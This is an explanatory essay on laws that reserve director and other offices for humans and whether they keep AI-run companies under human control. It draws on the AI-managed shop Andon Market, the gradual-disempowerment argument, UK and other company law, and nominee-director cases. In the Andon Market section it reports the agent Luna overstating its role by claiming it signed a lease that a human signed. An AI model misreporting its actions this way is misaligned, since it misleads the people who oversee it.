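# Laws that require a human director, professional or official, and whether they keep AI-run institutions under human control

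## What a natural-person requirement is, and why it matters when AI runs a firm

A natural-person requirement is a legal rule that only a human being may hold a given role. Many laws reserve the roles of company director, doctor, lawyer or minister for humans. UK company law, for example, requires every board to have at least one human director. Legislators wrote most of these rules so that somebody would answer for what an institution did, before anyone expected software to run one. Now that AI systems can do a good part of a manager's work, the rules could also help keep institutions under human control, but it is much less clear that they work well for that purpose.

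### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, shows the difficulty on a small scale. It opened on Union Street on 10 April 2026, and its manager is Luna, an AI agent, which is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending emails and placing orders. The shop was set up by Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI agents cope with real businesses. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna first ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen in the shop named a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

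Luna decides most of what a shop manager would decide. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, designed the brand, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also haggled with suppliers and signed the shop up for internet service and rubbish collection, according to *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC News report. Luna views still images from a security camera too. When it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it rewrote the staff handbook with stricter phone rules, which Petersson said felt "dystopian".

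People do the physical work: opening up, filling the shelves, cleaning, greeting customers and watching for shoplifters. Andon Labs' own staff opened the bank and email accounts and still approve significant purchases, although Fortune (2026) reported that the lab runs its shops and cafés on the premise of "no human decision-makers". By its own account, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Its post on the Andon Market blog, *On Running a Real Business*, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved, and a broken checkout tool that it had raised with "the Board". Luna's account is not very reliable, though. It told NBC that its work included signing the lease, but a human had signed it. An Andon Labs employee explained that some of these documents "legally require a wet signature and a notary".

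Legal responsibility for all this rests with Andon Labs. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reported that the lab formally employs every worker, on guaranteed pay. Luna's orders can also bind the business, because California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract even when no human has looked at the terms. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the lease, far more than Luna has to spend, and the landlord's claim is against Andon Labs. Luna wrote in its post, "If this store fails, it's my failure," but legally the failure would be Andon Labs'. The $13,000 the shop had lost by late April was the lab's money.

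The same goes for hiring. Luna turned down computer science students for lacking retail experience, and if a rejected applicant sued over its methods, the obvious defendant would be the employer, Andon Labs. Suppliers of hiring software can face claims too. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty sued a human resources platform after its clients had rejected more than one hundred of his applications. The court let the claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. A court can order either Andon Labs or Workday to pay.

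In August 2026 the shop made headlines as the first place where an AI had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and an Andon Labs employee told it to look the policy up. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. KQED's summary attributes the decision to Luna, but the sequence of events suggests that a human manager led the agent to a conclusion and then acted on it.

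### Persons, roles and control

Lawyers divide those who can have rights and duties into natural persons and legal persons. A natural person is a living human being. A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued, including companies. Strictly, this covers humans too, but the term is usually used for entities that are not human. Luna is neither a natural nor a legal person, so a human or a legal person such as a company has to own the candles it orders and employ the people it interviews.

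A company is a legal person that can act only through others, and company law gives them distinct roles. Shareholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors, which holds the ultimate power to manage the business. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the treasurer, to run it day to day. The limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form, has members instead of shareholders. The members own the company and either run it themselves or choose one or more managers to do so.

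These are legal offices, and someone can do the work of an office without holding it. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as an agent that "effectively acts as the chief executive officer" of the shop, but the chief executive of Andon Labs is Petersson. Luna's title of store manager is also a job description, unrelated to the legal office of LLC manager. No natural-person requirement prevented the experiment, because a company may let anyone or anything choose its stock and set its prices as long as the right kind of person holds its legal offices.

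The main limit of natural-person requirements is that they govern who may hold a role but not how the holder reaches decisions. A company might have one human director and an AI system that prepares every contract, budget and dismissal for signature. The company meets the requirement whether the director spends three days or three seconds on each document. Other parts of company law do affect how directors decide, above all the duty to take reasonable care, but courts usually apply them after something has gone wrong.

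Formal control is the legal power to decide, and it belongs to whoever holds the role. Effective control is the practical ability to understand, change or stop what an institution does. A human with only formal control is a figurehead. An AI-run company, one in which an AI system makes the ordinary business decisions, could have a figurehead as its director and still comply fully with a natural-person requirement.

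At Andon Market, the lab always has formal control, but who has effective control depends on the decision. In the dismissal, people at the lab had both, because they knew the facts, pressed the agent to reconsider and made the final decision. Luna has effective control over an order of greeting cards unless somebody checks it. Petersson has said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, but it can do so only if somebody notices. The lateness went on for a long time before anyone at the lab intervened.

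A person can work on the premises and have neither kind of control. In June two psychiatry researchers, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something at the shop while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, card or any other payment, because nobody had authorised it. Completing the purchase took about two weeks of emails.

The people who run Luna's software can presumably switch it off easily, but the shop's tills stop with it. Andon Labs can accept that because the shop is an experiment from which it never expected a profit. A firm that has customers to supply and wages to pay, and nobody left who knows how to do the agent's job, would find it very hard to switch its agent off.

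### The gradual loss of control argument

A weak human check at one shop matters little. The larger worry is gradual loss of control, in which humans lose influence over society without a takeover, as institutions stop depending on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that no single agent or event causes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in six claims.

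1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need human labour and thought in order to work at all. This need is easy to overlook, because no society has ever been without it.
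3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power buys political influence, which brings more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe.

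The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Employers pay people because they need their work, and firms make what people want because people have that money to spend. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. It has much less reason to do so if its revenue comes mainly from taxes on AI profits. On this view, institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Good intentions and good laws also mattered, but this dependence reinforced them.

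Ordinary competition pushes humans out of a firm's decisions, even if no manager wants that. As AI systems get better at investment, purchasing and planning, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that hand decisions over to AI. Human workers also bring costs from minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI systems.

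A natural-person requirement looks like a direct way to keep an AI-run firm under human control. A company that must have a human director cannot do entirely without people, and a director can refuse to sign. The rule binds every firm in the jurisdiction, so a firm with a human director does not have to compete with local rivals that have none. A director who risks a fine, a ban or prison also has a reason to ask what the AI system is doing.

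There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with dependence on the work and judgement of very large numbers of people, who can strike, quit or take their skills elsewhere, whereas the rule preserves dependence on only one signature. If any adult can serve as director, the owners can replace one who refuses, probably within the week. Competition will also still push firms to limit what the director does, even if they must have one, because a firm whose director approves everything immediately will outpace one whose director reads before approving. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that close oversight could work, since AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to follow.

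Legislatures can also drop the requirement. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Delaware has a draft bill that would let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of a new business form, the Artificial Intelligence Company. We would expect such proposals if the fifth claim is true, but a single draft that nobody has yet introduced is weak evidence for it.

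Kulveit and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They reply that the remedies depend on the systems that are under pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that gain from replacing workers will spend their growing wealth on influencing the state. The second objection is that humans would still own the companies and grow rich from them. They grant that this could happen, at least for a time, and call it relative disempowerment, in which people have more money than before but a shrinking say in where the economy goes.

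A more recent reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this paper alongside a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh (2025) and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans steadily lose power. That assumption does need defending, because chip factories, power stations and AI laboratories are part of the same economies and states that are supposed to be going wrong, and a serious enough breakdown could halt AI development too. The objection weakens the case for a smooth, irreversible loss of human power more than it weakens the claim about firms, because a company can hand its decisions to AI systems already on sale, even if better ones never arrive.

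Those systems have improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Nothing interrupted progress in those thirteen months, but humans did not lose much power either, so the figures hardly test the critics' point. Running a company also differs from completing a freelance project, which has a brief and an end. A manager has to remember in August the rules it wrote in spring, which Luna, on its older model, could not do. Still, an agent that matches professionals on two paid projects in five can take over much of what a firm does, and the human in the reserved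 seat will have more to keep up with.

### The four questions

Whether that human is more than a figurehead depends on facts that a rule usually doesn't specify. Readers can identify those facts by asking four questions about any law, bill or incident in which a human holds the role and an AI system does the work.

1. Who is the human? At Andon Market it is Petersson, Backlund and their staff at Andon Labs, who approve the significant purchases and reviewed the dismissal.
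2. What can they know? They can read Luna's messages and logs, though they let months of lateness go by before acting on it.
3. Can they stop the system? They can, at the price of closing the shop until somebody else learns to run it.
4. What do they lose if they fail? The money at stake is Andon Labs', and so are the duties to the workers, so the founders and staff stand to lose mainly through the company. Luna has nothing to lose.

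## United Kingdom: at least one human on every board

Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006, the United Kingdom's main company statute, requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The other directors can be companies, but according to the Act's explanatory notes, one company cannot be the sole director of another. The human director may also hold the seat through another office, as the Archbishop of Canterbury could.

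Before this Act, British law let a company fill its whole board with other companies (Bainbridge 2017, *Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom*). Section 155 came into force on 1 October 2008. Transitional provisions gave companies with no human director in November 2006 until October 2010 to appoint one.

The UK made the change because corporate directors (companies that sit on the boards of other companies) were hard to hold to account. *Corporate Directorship*, a Hong Kong Companies Registry consultation paper from when Hong Kong was considering a similar reform, explains why. A corporate director has to send a human delegate to meetings, and the delegate can change from one meeting to the next, so outsiders struggle to find out who is responsible for the business. The delegate is not a director, so does not owe the company a director's duties. British ministers considered a complete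 ban but worried about harming companies that used corporate directors for legitimate reasons. They settled for requiring at least one human on every board, so that somebody could be held accountable.

The law sets few requirements for the human director, who must be at least 16 but needs no qualifications and may live abroad. Enforcement is also light. If a company has no human director, the Secretary of State may direct it to appoint one, and must give it between one and three months to do so. The company and its officers commit an offence only if they ignore the direction, and the penalty is a fine.

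### Section 156A: the ban that has not started

In 2015 Parliament passed a much stricter rule, under which every director would have to be a natural person. The Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 added it to the Companies Act as section 156A. *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform* (2020), a consultation by the business department of the time (BEIS), justifies the rule on the grounds that corporate directors can obscure who owns a company, hide illicit activity and prevent individual accountability. Few British companies use corporate directors, but Bainbridge reports a Serious Fraud Office estimate that they figured in a quarter of its cases.

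Under section 156A, the appointment of anyone other than a natural person as a director would be void, so the appointee would never become a director. The company, the corporate appointee and any officer of either who was at fault would commit an offence. Anyone who purported to act as a director, or acted as a shadow director (someone who has not been appointed but whose instructions the directors usually follow), would still be liable for doing so. Section 156B lets the Secretary of State make exceptions with Parliament's approval, but even an excepted company would need at least one human director. Existing corporate directors would cease to be directors after twelve months.

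Section 156A is not in force, though a reader of the statute book could easily think it is. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* started the relevant part of the 2015 Act on 4 March 2024, but only to bring in section 156B, which lets ministers make exceptions to the ban. *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the reform timetable published by the company registrar, Companies House, gives dates up to April 2028 in its August 2026 version, but none for the restrictions on corporate directors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, updating *Companies House reform* (2026) in September, called the timing "unclear".

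Exceptions to the ban caused most of the delay. In 2014 the government proposed four, for listed companies, large corporate groups, charities and the trustees of pension funds. The 41 respondents suggested seven more between them. Officials feared the list would keep growing, so in March 2015 they proposed a principle instead. A company could serve as a director if all its own directors were human and named on a public register. In that consultation, 45 of the 58 respondents thought this struck the right balance. The ban was due to start in October 2016, but the government dropped the date without publicity. The National Law Review noticed this from a change to the Companies House website.

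When BEIS returned to the matter in 2020, it wanted to tie the exception to identity checks on directors, which needed new legislation and funding. Parliament passed the legislation in 2023 and the checks began in 2025, so that reason for waiting has largely gone. The planned exception has also narrowed. In 2020 BEIS wanted to let overseas companies qualify, but Companies House now expects to admit only UK entities whose directors are all human and have all passed an identity check.

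The ban would change less for AI-run companies than its wording suggests, because an AI system is not a person of any kind in UK law and so already cannot be a director. If a company announced its software as a director, the announcement would have no legal effect. On a literal reading, the company would not commit the new offence either, because section 156A is about "a person" who is not a natural person.

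The ban would matter more where AI systems control a board indirectly. A company can currently have a board of one human and four corporate directors, each of them an AI-run company. Boards normally decide by majority, so the human could lose every vote and the company would still comply with section 155. Section 156A would stop this, but the planned exception would still allow much of it. An AI-run company with a single human director has an all-human board, so it would qualify for the exception even if that director is a figurehead.

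### Identity checks

Requiring a human director does little if the person registered does not exist or does not know they are registered. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can act, either online through the government's login service or through an authorised firm such as an accountant's. Existing directors had to do so over the following year, when their company's annual confirmation statement fell due. Under section 167M of the Companies Act 2006, an unverified individual who acts as a director commits an offence, and so does a company that lets them.

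Companies House reported in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that about 90% of live companies had complied with identity verification after a year. It had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the process had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data.

The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions under the identity verification rules in September 2026, and the fines were small. *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (Insolvency Service, 2026) describes three directors of two companies. One was fined £166 for taking part in board decisions and signing accounts while unverified. Another was fined £80 for signing and delivering accounts. The largest fine, £307, went to a man who had verified his own identity but had not taken reasonable steps to stop his colleague from acting. All three also had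 to pay costs and a surcharge, and had convictions for their companies' late filings.

The third case is the most interesting here because the court punished a director for what he let somebody else do. The identity checks, by contrast, establish only that a director is a real person with a particular name. They make it harder for anyone, including an AI agent, to register a company with an invented director, but they don't test whether the director has ever seen the accounts. Under section 167M, an unverified director's acts are still valid, which protects customers and suppliers, who can't be expected to investigate the board before dealing with the company.

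### The duties that come with the seat

The Act makes more demands on directors once they are in office. Two of their duties matter most when software does the managing.

Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment. A director may take advice, but the decision must be the director's own. A 2013 commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, argued that this is impossible for someone who acts as "a mere cipher for another", which would rule out a nominee director who simply does as instructed. The two exceptions are following an agreement the company has properly entered into that restricts its directors' future discretion, and acting in a way the company's constitution authorises.

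Section 174 requires every director to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and skill expected of someone in that director's job. A director who knows more must use that knowledge as well. So a software engineer on a board ought to notice faults in an AI system that a director without technical training might reasonably miss.

Riley, in *AI and Company Directors*, works out what section 174 requires when a board hands decisions to AI. Directors must investigate a system properly before adopting it. They must then have adequate arrangements for monitoring its performance, because the courts treat monitoring the company's management as a core responsibility of directors, as in *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009). Riley doubts how well these duties will work in practice. AI systems are opaque, so directors may struggle to assess how well a system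 is performing, and judges may struggle to tell whether directors have met their duties.

Riley also thought in March 2026 that a "self-driving corporation" looked remote, because AI was handling routine, high-volume decisions, while boards make decisions that need judgment about the particular business. Andon Market, which opened a month later, is only one small shop, but Luna's work there already went beyond routine decisions.

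### A company with one director and an AI manager

Suppose a private company sells garden furniture online. Its only director, Helen, has verified her identity. An AI system sets the prices, hires the warehouse staff and signs contracts with suppliers in the company's name.

The company meets every rule about who must be on its board. A private company needs only one director (a public company needs two), and Helen is human and over 16. The company would also meet section 156A if that came into force. As at Andon Market, software may do the work as long as a human holds the office. A supplier would have a strong case that the company is bound by contracts it set the system up to make.

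Whether Helen breaks her duties depends on how she supervises the system. If she chose it after a trial, set limits on prices and on the size of contracts, reads a sample of its decisions and can overrule it, she has delegated work much as directors have always delegated it to employees, and is probably safe under both sections. If she approves whatever appears on her screen without reading it, she is probably in breach of section 173, because the judgment is no longer hers, and of section 174, because she isn't monitoring anything. She would be in more trouble if she had also ignored warnings, such as a run of complaints from rejected job applicants.

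Ashour, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, suggests that companies use their constitutions to authorise directors to rely on AI, by delegation or otherwise. This might well help Helen under section 173, which has an exception for conduct the constitution authorises. It wouldn't help her much under section 174, which has no such exception, because somebody still has to check an authorised system.

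One of Helen's duties also pushes her towards using the AI. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they believe is most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders. Riley reads this as requiring directors to deploy AI whenever it raises shareholder value overall, even at the expense of employees. Helen has some discretion, because the test is what she believes in good faith. But if the system plainly sets better prices than she does, she has a legal reason to let it set them, in addition to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

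The AI cannot be a director or shadow director of Helen's company, because the Companies Act 2006 defines each as a person. Section 250 treats any person who occupies the position of director as a director, whatever their title. Section 251 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on, which would otherwise describe the AI if Helen always does what it recommends. So the AI cannot owe duties, pay damages or serve a ban.

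A human or a company behind the AI could be a shadow director, though. Suppose the company's owner, Martin, writes the system's standing instructions, and Helen carries out whatever it produces. Martin is then directing the company through the software, and a court could find that he is a shadow director. The general duties would apply to him as far as they can. The firm that sold the software is much less likely to be a shadow director if it supplies the same product to thousands of customers and tells none of them what to do. If Helen set the system up herself, or if the AI's decisions don't follow anyone's instructions, there is no shadow director behind it.

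Even if Helen clearly breaches her duties, she may face no consequences for years. Directors owe these duties to the company, so the company would normally have to sue. If Helen owns all the shares, she would have to decide to sue herself. If the company becomes insolvent, a liquidator can bring its claims against her, and a court can disqualify her from being a director. A rejected applicant or an unpaid supplier would usually have a claim against the company, not against her.

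The register shows who the human director is, and has done so fairly reliably since 2025. Section 174 gives Helen a reason to know what the system does, and a court might decide that she knew too little. As the only director, she has the legal power to stop the system, but no rule requires that she be able to do so in practice, or that anyone be able to run the business if she did. She could face serious losses, but only if somebody brings a case.

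### India, Germany and Australia

Many countries go further than Britain and reserve every seat on the board for humans. In India, section 149 of the Companies Act 2013 requires every director to be an individual, and at least one must have lived in India for 182 days. Directors also need an identification number, which they get through a check linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system. The residence rule is useful because a director who lives in the country is easier to question and prosecute.

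In Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, the lawyer Jenil Jain argues that Indian law also has a way to reach people who stand behind an AI. Liability for a company's offences can extend to anyone on whose advice, directions or instructions the board is accustomed to act. Jain applies this to VITAL, a program that a Hong Kong venture fund said in 2014 it had given a seat on its board, and without whose approval it would not invest. Under the Indian rule, Jain writes, liability would fall on whoever configured or deployed the system, or habitually deferred to it. (The article also treats Britain's 2015 ban as if it were operating.)

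Germany's statutes on public and private companies reserve management seats for natural persons with full legal capacity, which excludes the 16-year-old whom British law would accept. Australia also requires directors to be natural persons. Its Corporations Act lets them delegate their powers to other people. Ashour notes that the Act does not expressly allow delegation to AI, although the provision's opening words leave room for a company's constitution to say otherwise. Corporate directors cannot outvote a human in any of these countries. However, a board of five humans who all approve what an AI system sends them still meets the membership rules, and it has the same weakness as Helen's board.

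### The case for AI directors

Some legal scholars want to drop the human requirement. The argument was first about letting companies serve as directors. Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, and Todd Henderson proposed letting specialist firms serve as a company's board, as accountancy firms serve as its auditors. Bainbridge thinks a flat ban on corporate directors would be unnecessary, because better disclosure could deal with the secrecy they allow and the law could hold the individuals who control a company personally liable.

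Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, extends the case to AI. American corporate law requires directors to be human, and Daeenabi would amend it so that corporations could choose to have AI systems as directors alongside humans and organisations. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can be useful in ways that human ones can't, and that the usual justifications for the requirement, many of them historical, are unsound. The note also argues that a compulsory human board fits poorly with American ideals of business and freedom of contract, which favour letting corporations choose the make-up of their boards. Daeenabi adds that the legal change would be simple to make.

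Zhaoyi Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which Heminway reviews in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), proposes a more detailed plan. Li would have AI systems serve as independent directors, the board members who are supposed to have no ties to management. Human directors may pursue their own interests at the shareholders' expense, those who are independent on paper may be friends of the chief executive, and the quality of their work varies a great deal. Li argues that an AI director could help with all of these problems by working in a role somewhere between a human director and a tool.

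Li's AI directors would always be a minority. The law would set a minimum number of humans, term limits, and rules on an AI's contract renewal and voting rights. Shareholders would have a statutory right to sue an AI director, and its decisions would have to meet the same standards of conduct as other directors' decisions. Li also answers many objections, including biased training data, reasoning that nobody can inspect, the loss of human moral judgment, and the risk that human directors would give the AI's opinion too much weight. The answers rely on technical remedies and careful procedures for choosing and supervising the systems and assessing their work.

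The main reply concerns liability. Jain, in Bar and Bench, argues that an AI director would leave no officer to hold responsible. Criminal liability for directors often depends on a state of mind, such as an intention to defraud, and Jain denies that an AI system can have one. In a civil case, shareholders who won against an AI director would have nothing to collect from it, because software has no assets of its own. Bainbridge and Henderson's specialist firms avoid this problem, since a firm has assets and can buy insurance. Li's right to sue would be useful only if the law also required someone to put up money to cover the AI's liabilities.

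This reply is very strong against a proposal for a board made up entirely of AI systems. It is weaker against Li's proposal, because the human majority would keep its own duties and could be sued as before. But a human director who voted with the AI would have the new excuse that a colleague with far more information had recommended the deal, and a court would have to decide how much deference was reasonable.

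An old complaint about corporate directors, that nobody could tell who would turn up to the next meeting, also applies to AI directors. A supplier can replace the model behind an AI director overnight, and Luna's model has already changed. Shareholders might elect one system and end up with another. Li's rules on terms and contract renewal could deal with this if they treated a change of model as a new appointment.

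Whether an AI director would be independent is harder to settle. Whoever builds or trains it can build in a bias, deliberately or not, even if, as Jain accepts, the system has no interests of its own to prefer. Li accepts that the programmers and the people who hire them would need to be impartial. If the chief executive picks the supplier, the AI is no more independent than a friend of the chief executive would be, and shareholders will find the problem much harder to notice.

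Heminway finishes the review unpersuaded that any board should recruit an AI member. But directors already use ordinary AI tools to help them make decisions, and Heminway asks how different that is from what Li proposes. One advantage of Li's proposal is that it would limit an AI to a minority of votes and put its role on record. In Helen's company, the AI can make nearly every decision, and the public register shows only Helen.

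## Human directors who do not decide: paid nominees and reliance on AI

For decades, people have taken money to be named as directors of companies they knew almost nothing about, and courts have had to decide what duties these figurehead directors owe. More recently, courts have begun to see genuine directors who rely on an AI system for much of their reading and thinking.

### Names for hire

A nominee director is a person registered as director who acts on another's instructions, often for a fee. Some nominees take an active part, such as a person whom a large investor nominates to a company's board and who attends meetings and votes. Others lend only their name for a fee, usually to an owner who wants to stay hidden or who needs a director in a particular country.

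In a typical arrangement where the nominee sells only the use of their name, the owner pays a fee and the nominee promises to act only on the owner's instructions. The company, acting through the nominee, grants the owner a power of attorney, a document that lets the owner sign contracts and operate the bank account in the company's name without asking the nominee. The nominee also signs an undated resignation letter. If the nominee becomes difficult, the owner can remove them by filling in the date.

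These directors owe the company the same legal duties as any other director, including, in Britain, the duty to exercise independent judgment. In practice they know only what the owner tells them, and they can block a transaction only until the owner uses the resignation letter they signed in advance. Their personal risk depends on whether anyone takes them to court.

In the 1990s the best-known nominee directors lived on Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reported that directorships provided perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the island's income. By January 1999 one resident, Phil Crowshaw, was a nominee director of 3,378 companies, which paid between £50 and £400 each. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, he could have given each company about 35 minutes a year.

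That month the High Court in Manchester disqualified him from acting as a director of any UK company. The case arose from the collapse of Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car hire firm with debts of £570,000. Crowshaw held directorships or other positions in 1,312 other UK companies at the time, and 16 companies he had directed had gone into some form of liquidation. He offered no defence. This appears to be the case lawyers cite as *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999).

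Piggott notes that Crowshaw broke no law by taking on more than 3,000 directorships. The courts objected to his ignoring the responsibilities that came with them. The Manchester court also convicted him of five offences under a law on unsolicited goods, over another company's dealings, although he did not know what that company had done. In June a Guernsey court disqualified him too, but he lost only five directorships as a result. He may still have been a director of more than 2,000 companies in Dublin and the Isle of Man.

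Crowshaw sold directorships for £50, which suggests he expected the legal duties of each one to cost him less than that, on average, in time, fines and lost business. The owners of AI-run companies could buy figureheads just as cheaply, and they wouldn't need many, because Britain's section 155 doesn't require each company to have a different human director.

Sanctions shrank the trade on Sark. One director there said fewer than 100 islanders were still in the business after the Manchester ruling, and another expected fewer than 30 once Guernsey started licensing directors. The trade continued elsewhere. In 2012 the Guardian, working with the BBC and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, linked more than 21,500 companies to 28 nominee directors, an average of over 750 each.

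Singapore regulates nominee directors. Its company law creates much of the demand for them, because every company needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore, and a foreign owner may not know anyone there. After a 2023 money-laundering case involving about S$3 billion of assets, Parliament passed tighter rules that took effect in June 2025. A person may now act as a nominee director as a business only if the appointment is arranged by a registered corporate service provider, a firm that sets up and administers companies for others. The provider must first be satisfied that the nominee is fit and proper. Companies must also tell the registrar which of their directors are nominees, which the public can see, and who nominated them, which only the authorities can see.

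If the director of an AI-run company takes orders from a human owner, outsiders would learn more about the company from a register like this than from the British one. The register would probably not list a director who simply follows an AI system. Singapore's definition of a nominee depends on the directions or wishes of another person, so it has the same gap as Britain's definition of a shadow director.

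### The Weavering fund

Directors can also be figureheads for their own relatives. Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund was a hedge fund registered in the Cayman Islands. Its only directors were Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom, the younger brother and the stepfather of Magnus Peterson, who ran the British firm that managed the fund's money.

The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal's judgment in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015) describes how Magnus Peterson hid the fund's losses. From 2005 he filled its balance sheet with fictitious interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other a floating rate. On paper the swaps were extremely profitable, and from mid-2006 they generally made up more than 70% of the fund's reported value. The other party to the swaps, Weavering Capital Fund, had almost no assets. Ekstrom was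 a director of that company throughout, and Stefan Peterson was until 2006. Both said they had thought it was dormant.

The fund's agreement with its manager gave the two men formal power to review everything the manager did and to overrule it in writing at any time. The master agreement for the swaps carried both men's signatures, one for each side, but neither remembered signing it. Magnus Peterson said he had copied their signatures with their permission.

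Investors began asking for their money back in October 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. The trial judge found that by early November the directors should have discovered who was on the other side of the swaps, and would then have realised that the fund was insolvent and put it into liquidation. Instead, over the following months, the fund paid departing investors more than $141 million that it could not recover. The judge put the fund's resulting loss at no less than $111 million, and in August 2011 he gave judgment against each director for that amount.

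The directors appealed and won. The fund's articles (its internal constitution) excused directors from liability for any loss unless it arose from their own "wilful neglect or default". As Conventus Law (2015) explains, the appeal court accepted that the two directors had been negligent. But it found that they had believed they were complying with their duties, so their neglect was not wilful and the clause protected them.

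Under a clause like this, a director who suspects that the checks are inadequate but carries on is more likely to be held liable than one who has never thought about it. The clause would also protect a director who sincerely believed that reading an AI system's monthly summary was enough supervision. In Britain, section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts directors from liability to their company for negligence, but the owner of an AI-run company can register it in a jurisdiction that allows such provisions.

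### What directors must read for themselves

Australian courts have given some of the most detailed rulings on how much directors must do personally. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the company regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued the directors of the shopping-centre group Centro for approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on the company's managers and auditors, who had missed the mistake.

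Justice Middleton held that this was not good enough. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes the central passage. Directors do not need "infinite knowledge or ability", and may leave the bookkeeping and the daily running of the business to others. But each of them must take an intelligent interest in the information they receive, understand it, and ask questions when the accounts call for it. This was a holding (a point the court had to decide to reach its result), and the directors lost because of it. The court declared that the non-executive directors (those with no management job in the company) had broken the law, but did not fine or ban them.

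The Federal Court's March 2026 decision in *ASIC v Bekier* brought AI into the same question. The case concerned how Star Entertainment, a casino company, handled the risks of money laundering and criminal activity. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that the directors argued nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages of board papers before each meeting, especially when some arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee was unsympathetic and, relying on *Healey*, wrote that a board can and must control the information it receives.

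The court nevertheless cleared all seven non-executive directors. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, they were entitled to rely on the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, to alert them to serious risks, and neither did. Some of the information was in the board papers, but sometimes understated or buried in an appendix. The law firm A&O Shearman adds that the thin written record helped the directors, because ASIC could not prove what they had known or discussed. Bekier and Martin had breached their duty of care, and ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that the court later banned and fined both.

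Nobody's liability depended on whether a director had used AI, so Justice Lee's comments on it are obiter, which means later courts may follow them but don't have to. The judgment's official summary, which appears in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, lists the impact of AI among the things the court considered.

Shadow AI Watch (2026) quotes the fullest passage of the remarks, in which Justice Lee finds nothing wrong in principle with directors getting help from AI but objects to their relying privately on "computer-generated distillations" that no agreed policy governs. He thinks a board should know how managers and directors are using AI to condense information, and that the duty of care still requires "informed human judgment". Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports his further point that managers should give directors papers they can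 digest without AI summaries.

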